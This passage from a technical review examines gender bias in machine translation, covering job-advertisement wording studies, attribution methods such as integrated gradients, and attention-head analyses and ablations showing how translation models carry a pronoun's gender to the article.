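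Effects on real job seekers are smaller and less regular. Hetjens and Hartmann analysed 256,934 German listings on the recruitment site StepStone. Titles with the feminine suffix *-in* tended to attract a larger share of views from women than masculine titles followed by *(m/w/d)*, the usual note that all genders may apply. Under their statistical model, forms such as *Lehrer\*in* ("teacher") would raise women's share of views from 40% to about 45%. This is a correlation, and employers who want to attract women may choose both the wording and the type of job to do so.

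In *The Gender of Opportunity*, Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) avoided that problem with a randomised experiment. They advertised 1,898 German jobs under either a masculine title, such as *Entwickler* ("developer"), or the inclusive *Entwickler:in*. Across all jobs, the title did not significantly change how many women applied. In business and management, the inclusive title drew about 2.4 more applications from women per advertisement, an increase of nearly 50%. It had no significant effect in marketing and sales or in IT as a whole, and applications from men did not fall in any category.

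Gorny and colleagues attribute the pattern to what women already believe about employers. In IT, a changed title may not be enough to overcome the expectation of a male workplace, while in marketing, women may learn little from it that they did not already assume. The explanation is plausible, but one positive result among three categories is modest evidence. That result, for business, is significant at the 5% level but would not be after a standard correction for three tests.

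Results from Spanish-language advertisements on a technology job platform also suggest that gender-neutral wording acts as a signal about the employer. In *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara found that neutral wording attracted more women only when few of the other advertisements those women considered used it. In the 2026 revision, they conclude that widespread adoption may have negligible short-run effects, though their experiments could not capture longer-term ones.

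If the wording works as a signal about the employer, the results apply only partly to machine translation. A company that automatically translates its English job advertisements into German may appear to have chosen the masculine *Entwickler* deliberately, and could lose applicants as a result. A masculine noun in a translated news story does not signal anything about an employer.

Large studies of English advertisements have found even less effect. According to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*, Castilla and Rho examined nearly 300,000 postings and 485,000 job seekers, then ran an experiment, and wording made almost no practical difference in either. However, they compared words such as "assertive" and "cooperative", which only hint at a gender, whereas a masculine job title states one, at least on a literal reading.

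### Translations that become training data

The last part of the claim is that biased translations end up on web pages, developers collect those pages, and the next model learns from them. Manna and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models inherit biases and may exacerbate them, but did not test this. As an invented example, suppose people use the masculine in 70% of cases where the gender is open, and a system trained on their text always outputs the more probable form. Its translations of those cases are then 100% masculine. If they make up a fifth of the next training set, the masculine share rises to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%.

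The share in later rounds depends on what makes up the other four-fifths. If it is always human text with a share of 70%, the total stays at 76% however many times developers repeat the process. If it is the previous mixture, the share rises to 80.8% in the next round and continues towards 100%. Developers can weaken the loop by filtering out machine translations, and users can weaken it by correcting the gender before they publish.

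Saunders and Byrne's gender-swapped training data are close to one round of this loop, because the original model translated them. They helped much less than the handwritten sentences, possibly because they inherited the model's errors, but the two sets also differed in size and content.

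## Measuring which source words decided the translation

When a model translates "The pilot said she was tired" with *il pilota*, the output doesn't show whether "she" had no influence on the article or too little to make it feminine. Attribution methods estimate that influence by scoring how much each source word contributed to a given output word.

The simplest method blanks out one source word at a time. Suppose the model gives *la* a probability of 69%. If blanking "she" lowers this to 20%, "she" scores 49 points, and if blanking "tired" lowers it to 67%, "tired" scores 2. But a sentence with a gap may be unlike anything in the training data, so the probability can also fall for reasons unrelated to the missing word.

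Other methods leave the sentence intact and use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the numbers in a word's vector changed very slightly. A gradient can miss an important word. If "she" gives *la* a lead of 7 logits, the probability of *la* is 99.9%, and slightly weakening the vector for "she" would hardly change it. The gradient is then close to zero, even though the pronoun decided the article.

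### Integrated gradients

To avoid this problem, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up the gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline that carries no information, such as a vector of zeros for every word, and runs in a straight line to the real sentence. The score of the input number *x*ᵢ is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

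Here F is the output to explain (for example, the probability of *la*), x is the real input, and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to the real input. In practice, researchers average the gradient over 20 to 300 points on this path. Each word's vector contains many numbers, each with its own score, so researchers combine these into one score per word.

The individual scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If *la* has a probability of 10% at the baseline and 69% for the sentence, the scores add up to 59 percentage points, and anything that favoured *il* has a negative score.

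Completeness requires the inputs' credit to add up to the change in output, but doesn't determine how to divide that credit. Suppose the output equals the smaller of two inputs. If one input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". The same difficulty arises in translation when a feminine article depends on both "she" and the words that connect "she" with the pilot.

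### Why *la* and not *il*

A high score for *la* may only mean that a word helped the model produce an article of any gender. Contrastive attribution removes this shared part by explaining the difference between two logits:

F = z(la) − z(il)

Integrated gradients are linear, so a word's contrastive score is its score for *la* minus its score for *il*. The table uses invented numbers and leaves out words that score zero.

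| Source word | Score for *la* | Score for *il* | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| pilot | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| she | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

"The" is the most important word by its score for *la* alone, but it has no effect on the gender. The contrastive scores add up to 2, so if the baseline favours neither article, *la* leads by 2 logits and has a probability of 88% when only the two articles are compared.

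*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) gives an English-to-French example in which the model has to refer back to a vase. The English word "vase" influences the choice of the pronoun *il* over the feminine *elle*, but so do the French words *nouveau vase*, which the model has already written and whose adjective is masculine. An analysis limited to source words would miss the influence of the French words.

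### Pronouns in wrongly gendered translations

In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) used integrated gradients to test whether models overlook the pronoun when they get the gender wrong. They had Flan-T5 and mT0, two encoder-decoder language models trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, translate the WinoMT sentences into Spanish and German. Each model came in five sizes, but only the largest versions, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters and mT0 with 13 billion, translated well enough to be useful.

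Flan-T5 had an overall accuracy of 65.1% in Spanish and 66.9% in German. mT0 scored 52.5% and 56.3%, below the older OPUS-MT models, which scored 56.8% and 62.0%. GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% in Spanish and 48.3% in German. These models are now out of date, but the breakdown by gender shows what the attribution scores were meant to help explain.

| Model and target language | Women, jobs associated with men | Women, jobs associated with women | Men, jobs associated with women | Men, jobs associated with men |
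|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Spanish | 39.5% | 76.4% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Flan-T5, German | 68.1% | 64.7% | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| mT0, Spanish | 11.5% | 36.6% | 86.0% | 94.3% |
| mT0, German | 21.7% | 38.9% | 86.2% | 91.9% |

mT0 used the masculine for most women even when the stereotype and the pronoun both favoured the feminine, so stereotypes alone cannot explain its errors.

For each translated occupation, Attanasio and colleagues calculated the scores of the English pronoun, the English occupation and, as a control, the sentence's first word, "The". They first had to find the occupation in the translation, and with their word list they could do so in 64% of Flan-T5's Spanish translations but only 39% of its German ones. The figures for mT0 were 70% and 49%.

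They report that the pronoun's score was about 14% lower when the translation got a woman's gender wrong than when it got it right, with no consistent difference for men. They conclude that models systematically overlook the pronoun when they misgender someone.

That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. A score that is 14% lower is still far from zero, and the direction of the difference is in some doubt. According to the results caption, positive values mean a higher score in correct translations, but the values for women are negative, which would reverse the finding. The caption is probably wrong, since the text and the remedy are both based on the opposite reading.

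The pronoun's score measures its influence on the occupation word as a whole rather than on the choice between masculine and feminine. In 9 of the 16 groups compared, "The" scored higher than the pronoun, although it doesn't indicate gender. The last step in combining the numbers also discards their sign, so a "she" that made *la mecánica* more likely could score equally high whether the translation was *la mecánica* or *el mecánico*.

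Their test of sentences with "they" points to the same problem. When Flan-T5 translated these into Spanish, the pronoun's median score was 0.16 when the occupation was translated as feminine and 0.09 when it was translated as masculine. "They" gives no reason to choose the feminine, so something else must explain the higher score, perhaps the particular occupations. Only about 9% of the 173 translations in this comparison were feminine, so the difference could also be due to chance.

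### A remedy with four examples

Attanasio and colleagues used the scores to choose examples for the prompt. They selected four WinoMT sentences from those in which the pronoun had scored lowest, covering both genders and both kinds of stereotype, and translated them by hand. They placed these translations before each new sentence. For comparison, they did the same with four randomly chosen sentences.

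The stereotype gap in the table is the model's performance on pro-stereotypical sentences minus its performance on anti-stereotypical ones, so zero would be ideal.

| Flan-T5's prompt | Spanish accuracy | Spanish stereotype gap | German accuracy | German stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.1% | 35.1 | 67.5% | −1.2 |
| Four random examples | 68.9% | 22.2 | 67.4% | 24.4 |
| Four examples with low pronoun scores | 72.2% | 19.6 | 69.8% | −10.4 |

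(The paper gives Flan-T5's German accuracy without examples as 66.9% in one place and 67.5% in another.)

In Spanish, random examples accounted for 3.8 of the 7.1 points of improvement. Choosing examples by their pronoun scores added another 3.3 points in Spanish and 2.4 in German, both statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen examples. Each WinoMT sentence mentions a second person of unknown gender, and Attanasio and colleagues tried making that person feminine, masculine or randomly either in the example translations. They reported the best of these three versions for the chosen examples, but only the random version for the baseline.

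The benefits were also uneven. The gap between men and women narrowed for therapists but grew from 0.38 to 0.70 for farmers. Some gains had little to do with gender. Flan-T5 switched from translating "clerk" as *el secretario* to the better *la empleada*, probably because "clerk" appeared in one of the examples.

Any part of a prompt, including the instruction and the examples, can influence a language model's output. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), a study of gender-neutral translation, therefore extends attribution from the source words to the rest of the prompt.

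### Sentences without a pronoun

If no pronoun settles the gender, attribution can show which other words influence the choice of gender in the translation. *What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, 2025) used OPUS-MT to translate 60 natural English sentences into German. Each is about a person whose gender is unspecified, as in "For someone who is normally a business writer, that is very valuable."

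Hackenbuchner and colleagues wrote a second version of each translation with the opposite gender. They then calculated contrastive scores at the first word where the two versions differed, such as *der* and *die*, so that the preceding words of the translation were the same in both. They used the attribution toolkit *Inseq* (2023), which has its own gender study that ranks 49 Turkish occupation terms and compares the ranking with US labour statistics.

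In a sentence about a "scotch maker" who wants to engage with a consumer, the top-scoring words for the gender of "consumer" were "scotch" (0.079), "maker" (0.075) and "engage" (0.052). The scores in each sentence initially added up to 1, so even "scotch" had less than 8% of the total. Hackenbuchner and colleagues then removed some tokens from the ranking, including the occupation itself, articles and the end-of-sentence marker, even though the marker was among the highest-scoring.

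Nouns made up 31% of the influential words and verbs 28.7%, followed by pronouns, names and adjectives. Most were only one or two grammatical links away from the word for the person. The analysis classifies the words by type and distance but not by the gender they favour, so it cannot show whether a word such as "scotch" generally makes *der* more likely.

The researchers also used data from an earlier study, in which 20 people per sentence had marked any words that affected their impression of the person's gender. Of the words that together made up the top 20% of the attribution score, 83% had been marked by at least one person. Hackenbuchner and colleagues conclude that the model and humans respond to very similar contexts.

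The overlap overstates how closely people and the model agree, because 20 people together can mark a large part of a sentence. When the selection grew to cover the top 50% of the score, the overlap fell only to 75%, so people had also marked many of the words that mattered less to the model. When a word counted only if at least two people had marked it, the highest overlap was 68%. People also relied more than the model did on names, adjectives, and words further from the person.

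Hackenbuchner and colleagues do not claim that their scores explain the model faithfully. Overlap with human judgement cannot establish that, since a model may rely on words that no person would consider relevant. Two follow-ups broaden the first study's narrow scope. The conference version, Hackenbuchner's *What Triggers My Model?* (2026), adds Spanish. *Explaining GAND* (Hackenbuchner, Degraeuwe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of natural ambiguous sentences and applies contrastive attribution to some of them.

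### Removing gender from a speaker's voice

A more direct check is to remove the highest-scoring parts of the input and see whether the gender in the translation changes. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) did this for speech translation, where "I was curious" can become Italian *curiosa* or *curioso* depending on the speaker. The method divides a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, into segments, repeatedly masks random groups of them, and records how the probabilities of the two words change.

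They compared two ways of scoring a change. In the formulas, *t* is the word the model wrote, *f* is the alternative, and p̃ is a probability after masking:

difference score = (p(t) − p̃(t)) − (p(f) − p̃(f))

relative score = p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)) − p̃(t) / (p̃(t) + p̃(f))

Suppose *curiosa* has a probability of 80% and *curioso* 2%. Masking the word "curious" might lower these to 8% and 0.2%. The difference score is then 0.70, even though the ratio between the two forms has not changed, while the relative score is correctly zero. If masking another segment instead lowers *curiosa* to 30% and raises *curioso* to 52%, the relative score is 0.61.

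The choice of formula made a large difference. For English to French, the difference scores correlated at 0.93 with scores from a method that ignored the alternative word, compared with 0.33 for the relative scores. When the 2% of the sound with the highest difference scores was removed, the model wrote one of the two expected forms in fewer than 20% of cases. With the relative scores, it still did so in more than 30% of cases after 20% of the sound was removed. A contrastive method can therefore produce a misleading ranking if one of the two words is much more probable than the other.

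Conti and colleagues removed the 5% of the sound with the highest relative scores. Among cases where the model still wrote either the feminine or the masculine form, more than 70% of feminine French forms became masculine. Changes from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%. In their follow-up on the decoder's masculine preference, they reported the rates for three languages and two kinds of model, after removing up to 20% of the sound.

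| Target language | Transformer, feminine to masculine | Transformer, masculine to feminine | Conformer, feminine to masculine | Conformer, masculine to feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 60.8% | 19.2% | 47.5% | 33.6% |
| French | 66.7% | 24.9% | 51.0% | 37.6% |
| Italian | 52.2% | 21.1% | 44.7% | 41.3% |

A masculine default would produce this asymmetry, because the model would use masculine forms even with little evidence from the voice. The smaller difference in the Conformer models is consistent with their weaker masculine preference when the decoder works without sound. In Italian, the Conformer models' two rates were almost equal, so the asymmetry is not a general feature of speech translation.

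The scores also showed which words the models used to determine the speaker's gender. "I" was the highest-scoring word in 36% to 46% of the cases in which the transformer's output changed gender. Although "I" doesn't indicate gender in text, in speech it carries the sound of the speaker's voice, and the transformer seems to use it much as a text model uses "she". The Conformers relied less often on "I" and related words such as "my", and they were much less accurate for women.

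Earlier studies assumed that speech translation models identify the speaker's gender mainly by pitch. Conti and colleagues instead found the highest scores in the range of the formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels and also differ between men's and women's voices. Pitch may still contribute, because nearly every change of gender also involved removing some sound from the pitch range.

### From source words to parts of the model

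None of these methods can locate the part of a model that carries the gender. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to give the same scores to any two networks that produce the same output for every input, however the networks work inside. A model in which one attention head carries gender from "she" to the article could therefore have the same score for "she" as a model that spreads the task over fifty heads. Masking has the same limitation because it also compares only inputs and outputs.

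A score for "she" also combines the pronoun's influence on the article along every route, including indirect ones through words such as "was", whereas each attention weight that Manna and colleagues examined belongs to one head.

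## Observing which attention heads attend to the pronoun

Before anyone looked for heads that carry information about a person's gender, studies of translation models had found that attention can link pronouns to nouns and that some heads have specialised roles.

### Early evidence from translation models

The Russian translation of "it" depends on the grammatical gender of the noun that "it" replaces, and that noun is often in the previous sentence. In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* (2018), Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues built an English-Russian model for film subtitles in which information from the previous sentence could enter only through one attention layer. The weights in that layer therefore show which earlier words the model drew on.

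On average, the model gave the previous sentence more attention weight when processing "it" than when processing any other word. For sentences with several candidate nouns, the researchers compared the most heavily weighted word with the noun that human readers chose. The model's word matched the readers' choice in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for always picking the last noun. The model had learned to link pronouns to nouns from translations alone.

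Access to the previous sentence raised the BLEU score by 4.8 points, from 21.8 to 26.6, where the human translation had a feminine pronoun, but by only 0.3 where it had a masculine one. Voita and colleagues explain that the model without context already tended to translate "it" as masculine. The pattern resembles the masculine default for occupations, although the genders here are those of nouns like "heart", not of people. The study averaged the attention weights over all heads in the layer, so its results don't show whether one head or several linked the pronoun to its noun.

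A year later, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, examined heads one by one. Their models had 48 heads in the encoder, and only a few in each layer contributed much to the output. Most of these important heads had a recognisable role:

- Positional heads gave their highest weight to the word just before or just after, at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads linked words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject.
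- One head in the first layer gave its highest weight mostly to the rarest words in the sentence.

To find out whether the other heads mattered, the researchers multiplied each head's output by a gate that could close to zero. They then continued training with a penalty on open gates:

new loss = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

A larger λ closes more gates. In the English-Russian subtitle model, 4 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU points of the full model. For a more varied set of texts, 10 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 points. Heads with identifiable roles were removed last.

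The result is weaker evidence about gender than it may seem. The encoder kept training while the gates closed, and other heads took over some roles, so the removed heads may have been useful in the original model. One wrong article in a sentence also barely changes the BLEU score. Voita and colleagues tested grammatical relations involving subjects, objects, adjectives and adverbs, but not the relation between a pronoun and the noun it refers to.

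Later work still treats specialisation and redundancy as normal. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) lists both as consistent findings and adds that a head's effect can depend on the context. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that about one head per hidden feature of the data was enough in a simplified mathematical model with certain alternatives to the usual softmax.

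### Shared and language-specific models

The first such analysis of gender was in work on multilingual translation. In *Interpreting Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2022) compared a shared model, which uses one encoder and one decoder for all languages, with a language-specific model, which has a separate encoder and decoder for each. Both were trained on the same European Parliament texts in English, German, Spanish and French. They also trained ordinary bilingual models. An earlier version of the paper, *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, made the same comparison with Russian added to the training data. The table shows accuracy on WinoMT.

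| Target language | Bilingual | Shared | Language-specific | Shared, with Russian | Language-specific, with Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64.1% | 53.9% | 56.3% | 51.7% | 65.5% |
| Spanish | 46.0% | 51.7% | 54.2% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| French | 42.2% | 45.6% | 45.8% | 43.7% | 49.1% |

The language-specific design did better in every row, though its lead in French was tiny until Russian was added. The shared model did slightly better in translation into Russian, with 35.4% against 32.1%.

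To find out why, Costa-jussà and colleagues first measured how much gender information the encoder had stored. They took the encoder's vectors for "The" and for the occupation in 1,000 WinoMT sentences, trained a simple classifier to predict the person's gender from them, and tested it on the other 2,888. "The" is the same word in every sentence, so any gender information in its vector must have come from the context through attention. The classifier did better with vectors from the language-specific model than from the shared one, and best with those from the bilingual English-German model, which also had the highest translation accuracy before the researchers added Russian.

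They then measured which English words the decoder drew on when it wrote the article. The shared model relied more on "The" and the occupation, while the language-specific model relied more on the rest of the sentence, which includes the pronoun. They conclude that drawing on a wider range of words reduces gender bias.

The bilingual German model complicates that conclusion. Attention in its second decoder layer was highly concentrated on the English "The", yet its translations were the most accurate of the original group. The 2020 version explains that this does no harm when the vector for "The" already contains the person's gender. Narrow attention is therefore a problem only if the encoder has not moved the gender into the words the decoder uses. "The rest of the sentence" also includes much more than the pronoun, and the results are for layers, not individual heads.

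### From the occupation to the pronoun in an encoder

In 2025, Manna and colleagues measured attention from occupations to pronouns in the same three encoder-decoder models that they had tested on minimal pairs. For each English sentence, they recorded the weight that each encoder head gave to the pronoun when it updated the occupation's vector. They averaged the weights over tokens if the model had split a word into several, and then over all sentences in the pairs that the model had translated correctly.

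A head stood out if its attention to the pronoun was well above 0.08, the share the pronoun would get if attention were spread evenly across a sentence of average length. One of OPUS-MT's 48 encoder heads stood out, in the second layer. NLLB-200 and mBART have 192 encoder heads each, and at least two stood out in each model, in the middle to deep layers of NLLB-200 and the deep layers of mBART. The decoder's cross-attention heads showed no notable pattern.

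The even share is only a rough guide, because few heads spread their weight evenly. Heads that behave very differently can also have the same average. A mean weight of 0.20 could come from a head that gives the pronoun 0.20 in every sentence, or from one that gives it 1.00 in a fifth of the sentences and nothing in the rest.

When Manna and colleagues separated the sentences by pronoun, they found that a few heads attended strongly to "she" and "her", while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and spread over more heads. This was clearest in OPUS-MT and mBART. In NLLB-200, some heads responded more to feminine pronouns and others more to masculine ones. The researchers connect the overall pattern with a masculine default, since a model that produces the masculine anyway needs less information from "he".

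The sentences in this comparison differ both in the pronoun's gender and in whether it fits the occupation's stereotype. OPUS-MT translated only about 97 pairs correctly, and most involved occupations associated with women, such as librarian, where "she" fits the stereotype and "he" contradicts it. A strong attention weight between "librarian" and "she" could therefore reflect a learned association between the two words, as Manna and colleagues acknowledge. The same problem affects NLLB-200 and mBART, though less severely.

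The imbalance also makes it less straightforward to argue that a pronoun draws more attention when the model needs it to choose the gender. If a model would write the feminine *la bibliotecaria* without any pronoun, then "he" has to change the output, and one would expect it to draw the stronger weight. Whether these models would write the feminine by default is unknown, because no one has published a measurement of their Prior Bias.

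Manna and colleagues also suggest that attending to the pronoun in several layers may help, since the two models with more than one prominent head had a higher MPA than OPUS-MT. Three models are too few to support this, especially since NLLB-200 and mBART also have four times as many encoder heads as OPUS-MT and were trained differently.

### Reading attention while the model writes the article

In a decoder-only model, the English occupation's vector cannot include the gender of a pronoun that comes later, so attention to the pronoun has to be measured while the model writes the translation. In March 2026, Manna and colleagues recorded the attention weight on the pronoun at the steps where Llama2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct wrote the Italian article and noun. They used 195 correct pairs for each model and reported the results for feminine pronouns, which again received stronger attention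 than masculine ones.

Almost all of the attention to the pronoun was in layers 8 to 20 of 32. Two heads in layer 15 stood out. The table gives their average attention weight on the feminine pronoun while the model was translating the word for the person the pronoun refers to, and while it was translating the word for the other person in the sentence.

| Model | Head 10, right person | Head 10, other person | Head 25, right person | Head 25, other person |
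|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| TowerBase | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| TowerInstruct | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

These weights are more notable than similar weights in an encoder would be, because at this point the model can also attend to the instruction and the translation so far. If it spread its attention evenly, each token would get a weight well below 0.08.

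In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", the heads give "her" substantial weight while the model translates "doctor" but very little while it translates "nurse". This difference shows that the heads do more than pick out any pronoun in the text. The analysis covers only correct translations, so it doesn't show whether the same heads link the pronoun to the wrong person when the model makes a mistake.

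A second check concerned the prompt. TowerInstruct's prompt contains extra markers that the other two models don't receive, and these could have drawn weight away from the sentence. The total weight on the prompt was nearly identical in all three models, at 0.77 to 0.78. (The paper prints these figures with a percent sign, but they appear to be proportions.)

Most of the increase in attention came between Llama2 and TowerBase, when head 10's weight rose from 0.11 to 0.17. The translations did not improve at that stage, since MPA and the masculine prior barely changed. MPA rose sharply only after instruction tuning, which added 0.02 to head 10's weight and nothing to head 25's.

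Manna and colleagues infer that TowerBase had already learned to find the pronoun, and that instruction tuning taught the model to use it. That is plausible, but the attention weights cannot confirm it. Instruction tuning might have changed what these heads copy, how later layers use it, or other heads altogether. The 195 pairs could also differ between the models, since the researchers matched the number of pairs but do not say they used the same ones.

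None of the three papers by Manna and colleagues compares these attention weights with those for the pairs that each model got wrong, which would help show where the errors arise. If head 10 also gave "she" a weight of 0.17 in TowerBase's failures, the model must have lost the gender information later. If the weight was close to zero, the head had not attended to the pronoun.

### The same sentences before and after tuning

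In November 2026, Manna and colleagues compared general models with their translation-tuned versions on the same sentences. The comparison covered Italian, Spanish, French and German. It used only pairs that both versions had translated correctly, which left between 94 and 326 pairs, depending on the models and the language.

They first tested whether feminine pronouns really draw more attention. For each pair, they averaged the weight on the pronoun over every head in the model and subtracted the average for "he" from the average for "she". They then ranked the differences by size, ignoring the sign, and compared the ranks of the positive differences (*R*₊) with those of the negative ones (*R*₋):

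r = (*R*₊ − *R*₋) / (*R*₊ + *R*₋)

Suppose that four pairs have differences of 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and −0.001. Their ranks by absolute size are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so r is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. A value of 1 means that the feminine pronoun drew more attention in every pair, and 0 means that the ranks favoring each gender have equal sums.

Feminine pronouns received more attention on average than masculine pronouns in every model and language, and the difference was always statistically significant (r between 0.40 and 0.97). The averages are tiny because most heads give the pronoun almost no weight. In TowerInstruct's Italian translations, for example, they were 0.006 for feminine pronouns and 0.004 for masculine pronouns.

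The earlier problem with stereotypes also affects this result. A pair had to be correct in the general model too, and most of the general models' correct pairs involved occupations associated with women, so the shared pairs are probably just as unbalanced. TowerPlus would allow a fairer test, because its own correct pairs are divided almost evenly between the two kinds of occupation, but the published comparison does not separate them.

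Another possible explanation, which Manna and colleagues suggested in March, is that feminine pronouns draw more attention to compensate for being less common in training data. Some heads do favour uncommon words, whatever their gender, such as the rare-word head that Voita and colleagues found in 2019.

The second set of tests compared attention before and after tuning. The middle columns of the table list the languages in which average attention across all heads rose significantly. The last two columns give the share of individual heads whose attention rose significantly.

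| Change of model | Average rose, feminine | Average rose, masculine | Heads with an increase, feminine | Heads with an increase, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 to TowerInstruct | All four | None | 21.9% to 26.5% | 17.3% to 21.3% |
| Gemma2 to GemmaX2 | Italian, German | All four | 38.1% to 43.5% | 44.9% to 49.0% |
| Gemma2 to TowerPlus | All four | All four | 47.8% to 48.8% | 46.0% to 49.7% |

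A few heads had the largest increases, and they were mostly the same heads in all four languages. They included heads 10 and 25 in layer 15 of TowerInstruct, and head 16 in layer 19 of the models based on Gemma2. In TowerPlus, one head's average weight on the feminine pronoun rose by 0.46 in German. The largest rise in TowerInstruct was 0.15.

The percentages of heads don't show how much attention changed overall, because a significant increase can be very small if it is consistent across sentences, and the tests could detect only increases. In GemmaX2's Spanish translations, 43.5% of heads gave the feminine pronoun more weight after tuning, but the average over all heads did not rise, so other heads must have given it less.

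GemmaX2 also shows that better translations do not require more attention to feminine pronouns overall. Its MPA in Spanish was more than three times as high as Gemma2's without such an increase. The improvement may have come from stronger weights in a few heads or from something attention weights do not measure.

### Whether attention weights explain a translation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about how much attention weights reveal. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that they could often replace the attention weights in older recurrent networks with very different ones, with little effect on the prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a model's actual weights are not meaningless just because other weights give the same result. They also argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects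 of an explanation. Bibal and colleagues reviewed the debate in 2022 and reached no simple verdict.

Pruthi and colleagues (2020), whom Costa-jussà and colleagues cite among the critics, trained models to give certain words very little attention and showed that the models still relied on those words. A low weight on "she" therefore does not prove that the pronoun had no influence.

One reason is that a weight leaves out the size of what the head copies. Costa-jussà and colleagues used a measure that includes it, which Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed in 2020:

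contribution of word *i* = ‖αᵢ f(hᵢ)‖

Here αᵢ is the attention weight, hᵢ is the encoder's vector for the word, and f(hᵢ) is that vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. The double bars denote vector length. If a head gives "The" a weight of 0.6 and "she" a weight of 0.2, but the transformed vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 4, the contributions are 0.3 for "The" and 0.8 for "she", so "she" contributes more despite its lower weight.

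Such cases seem to be common. In the 2018 subtitle model, most of the attention to the previous sentence went to the markers for its beginning and end. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model attended to these uninformative positions when it had nothing to take from the context, because softmax forces the weights to add up to 1 even if no word is relevant.

Including the vector's length solves only part of the problem, because a long vector may not carry gender information. Testing whether it does would require measuring how much the copied vector raises the logit of *la* relative to that of *il*. The three studies by Manna and colleagues used only the attention weights.

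Ranking heads by their attention to the pronoun can also miss heads that get the gender indirectly. A head that picks up the gender from "was" may be essential to the translation and still rank last. In an encoder, the gender could likewise reach "pilot" through an intermediate word.

Manna and colleagues accept these objections and describe their attention results as correlational. In the November 2026 paper, they use the weights to list candidate heads for each model and then switch those heads off. For that purpose, the weights only have to pick out the heads that matter better than chance would.

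## Switching off attention heads in translation models

If an attention head passes the pronoun's gender to the article, switching off that head should change the article. Researchers call this test an ablation. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna and colleagues ran it on three language models tuned for translation: TowerInstruct, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus.

### The procedure

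For each model and target language, the experiment had four steps:

1. Take the minimal pairs that the model translates correctly, and rank all its heads by the average attention weight they give to the pronoun while the model writes the article and noun. Sentences with "he" and sentences with "she" get separate rankings.
2. Set the output of the top-ranked head to zero and record the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles. If a gender has more than one possible article, such as Italian *il* and *lo*, use the more probable one.
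3. Do the same with the top two heads switched off together, then the top three, and so on up to 20.
4. Repeat the procedure with equal numbers of randomly chosen heads.

The experiment needs correct pairs because switching off a head can only show that it helps if the model gets the answer right with the head on. If a model already writes *il pilota* for a woman, switching off a head cannot reveal whether that head normally supports *la*. Manna and colleagues also dropped cases in which the intact model gave the wrong article a higher probability than the right one, since the automatic scoring had probably mislabelled them.

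The comparison works only if each article belongs to one gender and is a single token. German does not meet the first condition because articles such as *der* can belong to more than one gender. In French, *le journaliste* and *la journaliste* could stay in the test, but *l'artiste* could not. After these exclusions, 336 to 765 pairs remained for each model and language, or 46% to 69% of the pairs the model had translated correctly.

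### How often the article changed

In TowerInstruct's translations of sentences with "she", the masculine article became more probable than the feminine, on average, after four heads were removed in Italian, five in French and six in Spanish. In GemmaX2, the probability of the feminine article dropped when the top-ranked head was removed, then held fairly steady until a larger drop at the seventh head in Italian and French and the twelfth in Spanish. The heads in between apparently contributed little, although they had ranked highly for attention. In TowerPlus, the probability declined gradually.

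In sentences with "he", the probabilities hardly moved. Removing up to 20 random heads also made almost no difference, whichever pronoun the sentence contained.

Average probabilities don't show how often the more probable article changes, so Manna and colleagues also calculated flip rates. A flip occurs when the intact model gives the right article a higher probability than the wrong one, and removing the heads reverses that order. The last column of the table repeats each model's masculine prior, the share of masculine forms it produces when the pronoun is "they".

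| Model and language | Heads removed | Feminine flips | Masculine flips | Masculine prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct, Italian | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% | 76.3% |
| TowerInstruct, French | 5 of 1,024 | 79.1% | 4.3% | 73.3% |
| TowerInstruct, Spanish | 6 of 1,024 | 74.7% | 6.2% | 77.7% |
| GemmaX2, Italian | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% | 78.1% |
| GemmaX2, French | 17 of 672 | 51.9% | 8.1% | 73.0% |
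| GemmaX2, Spanish | 17 of 672 | 51.1% | 5.0% | 73.4% |
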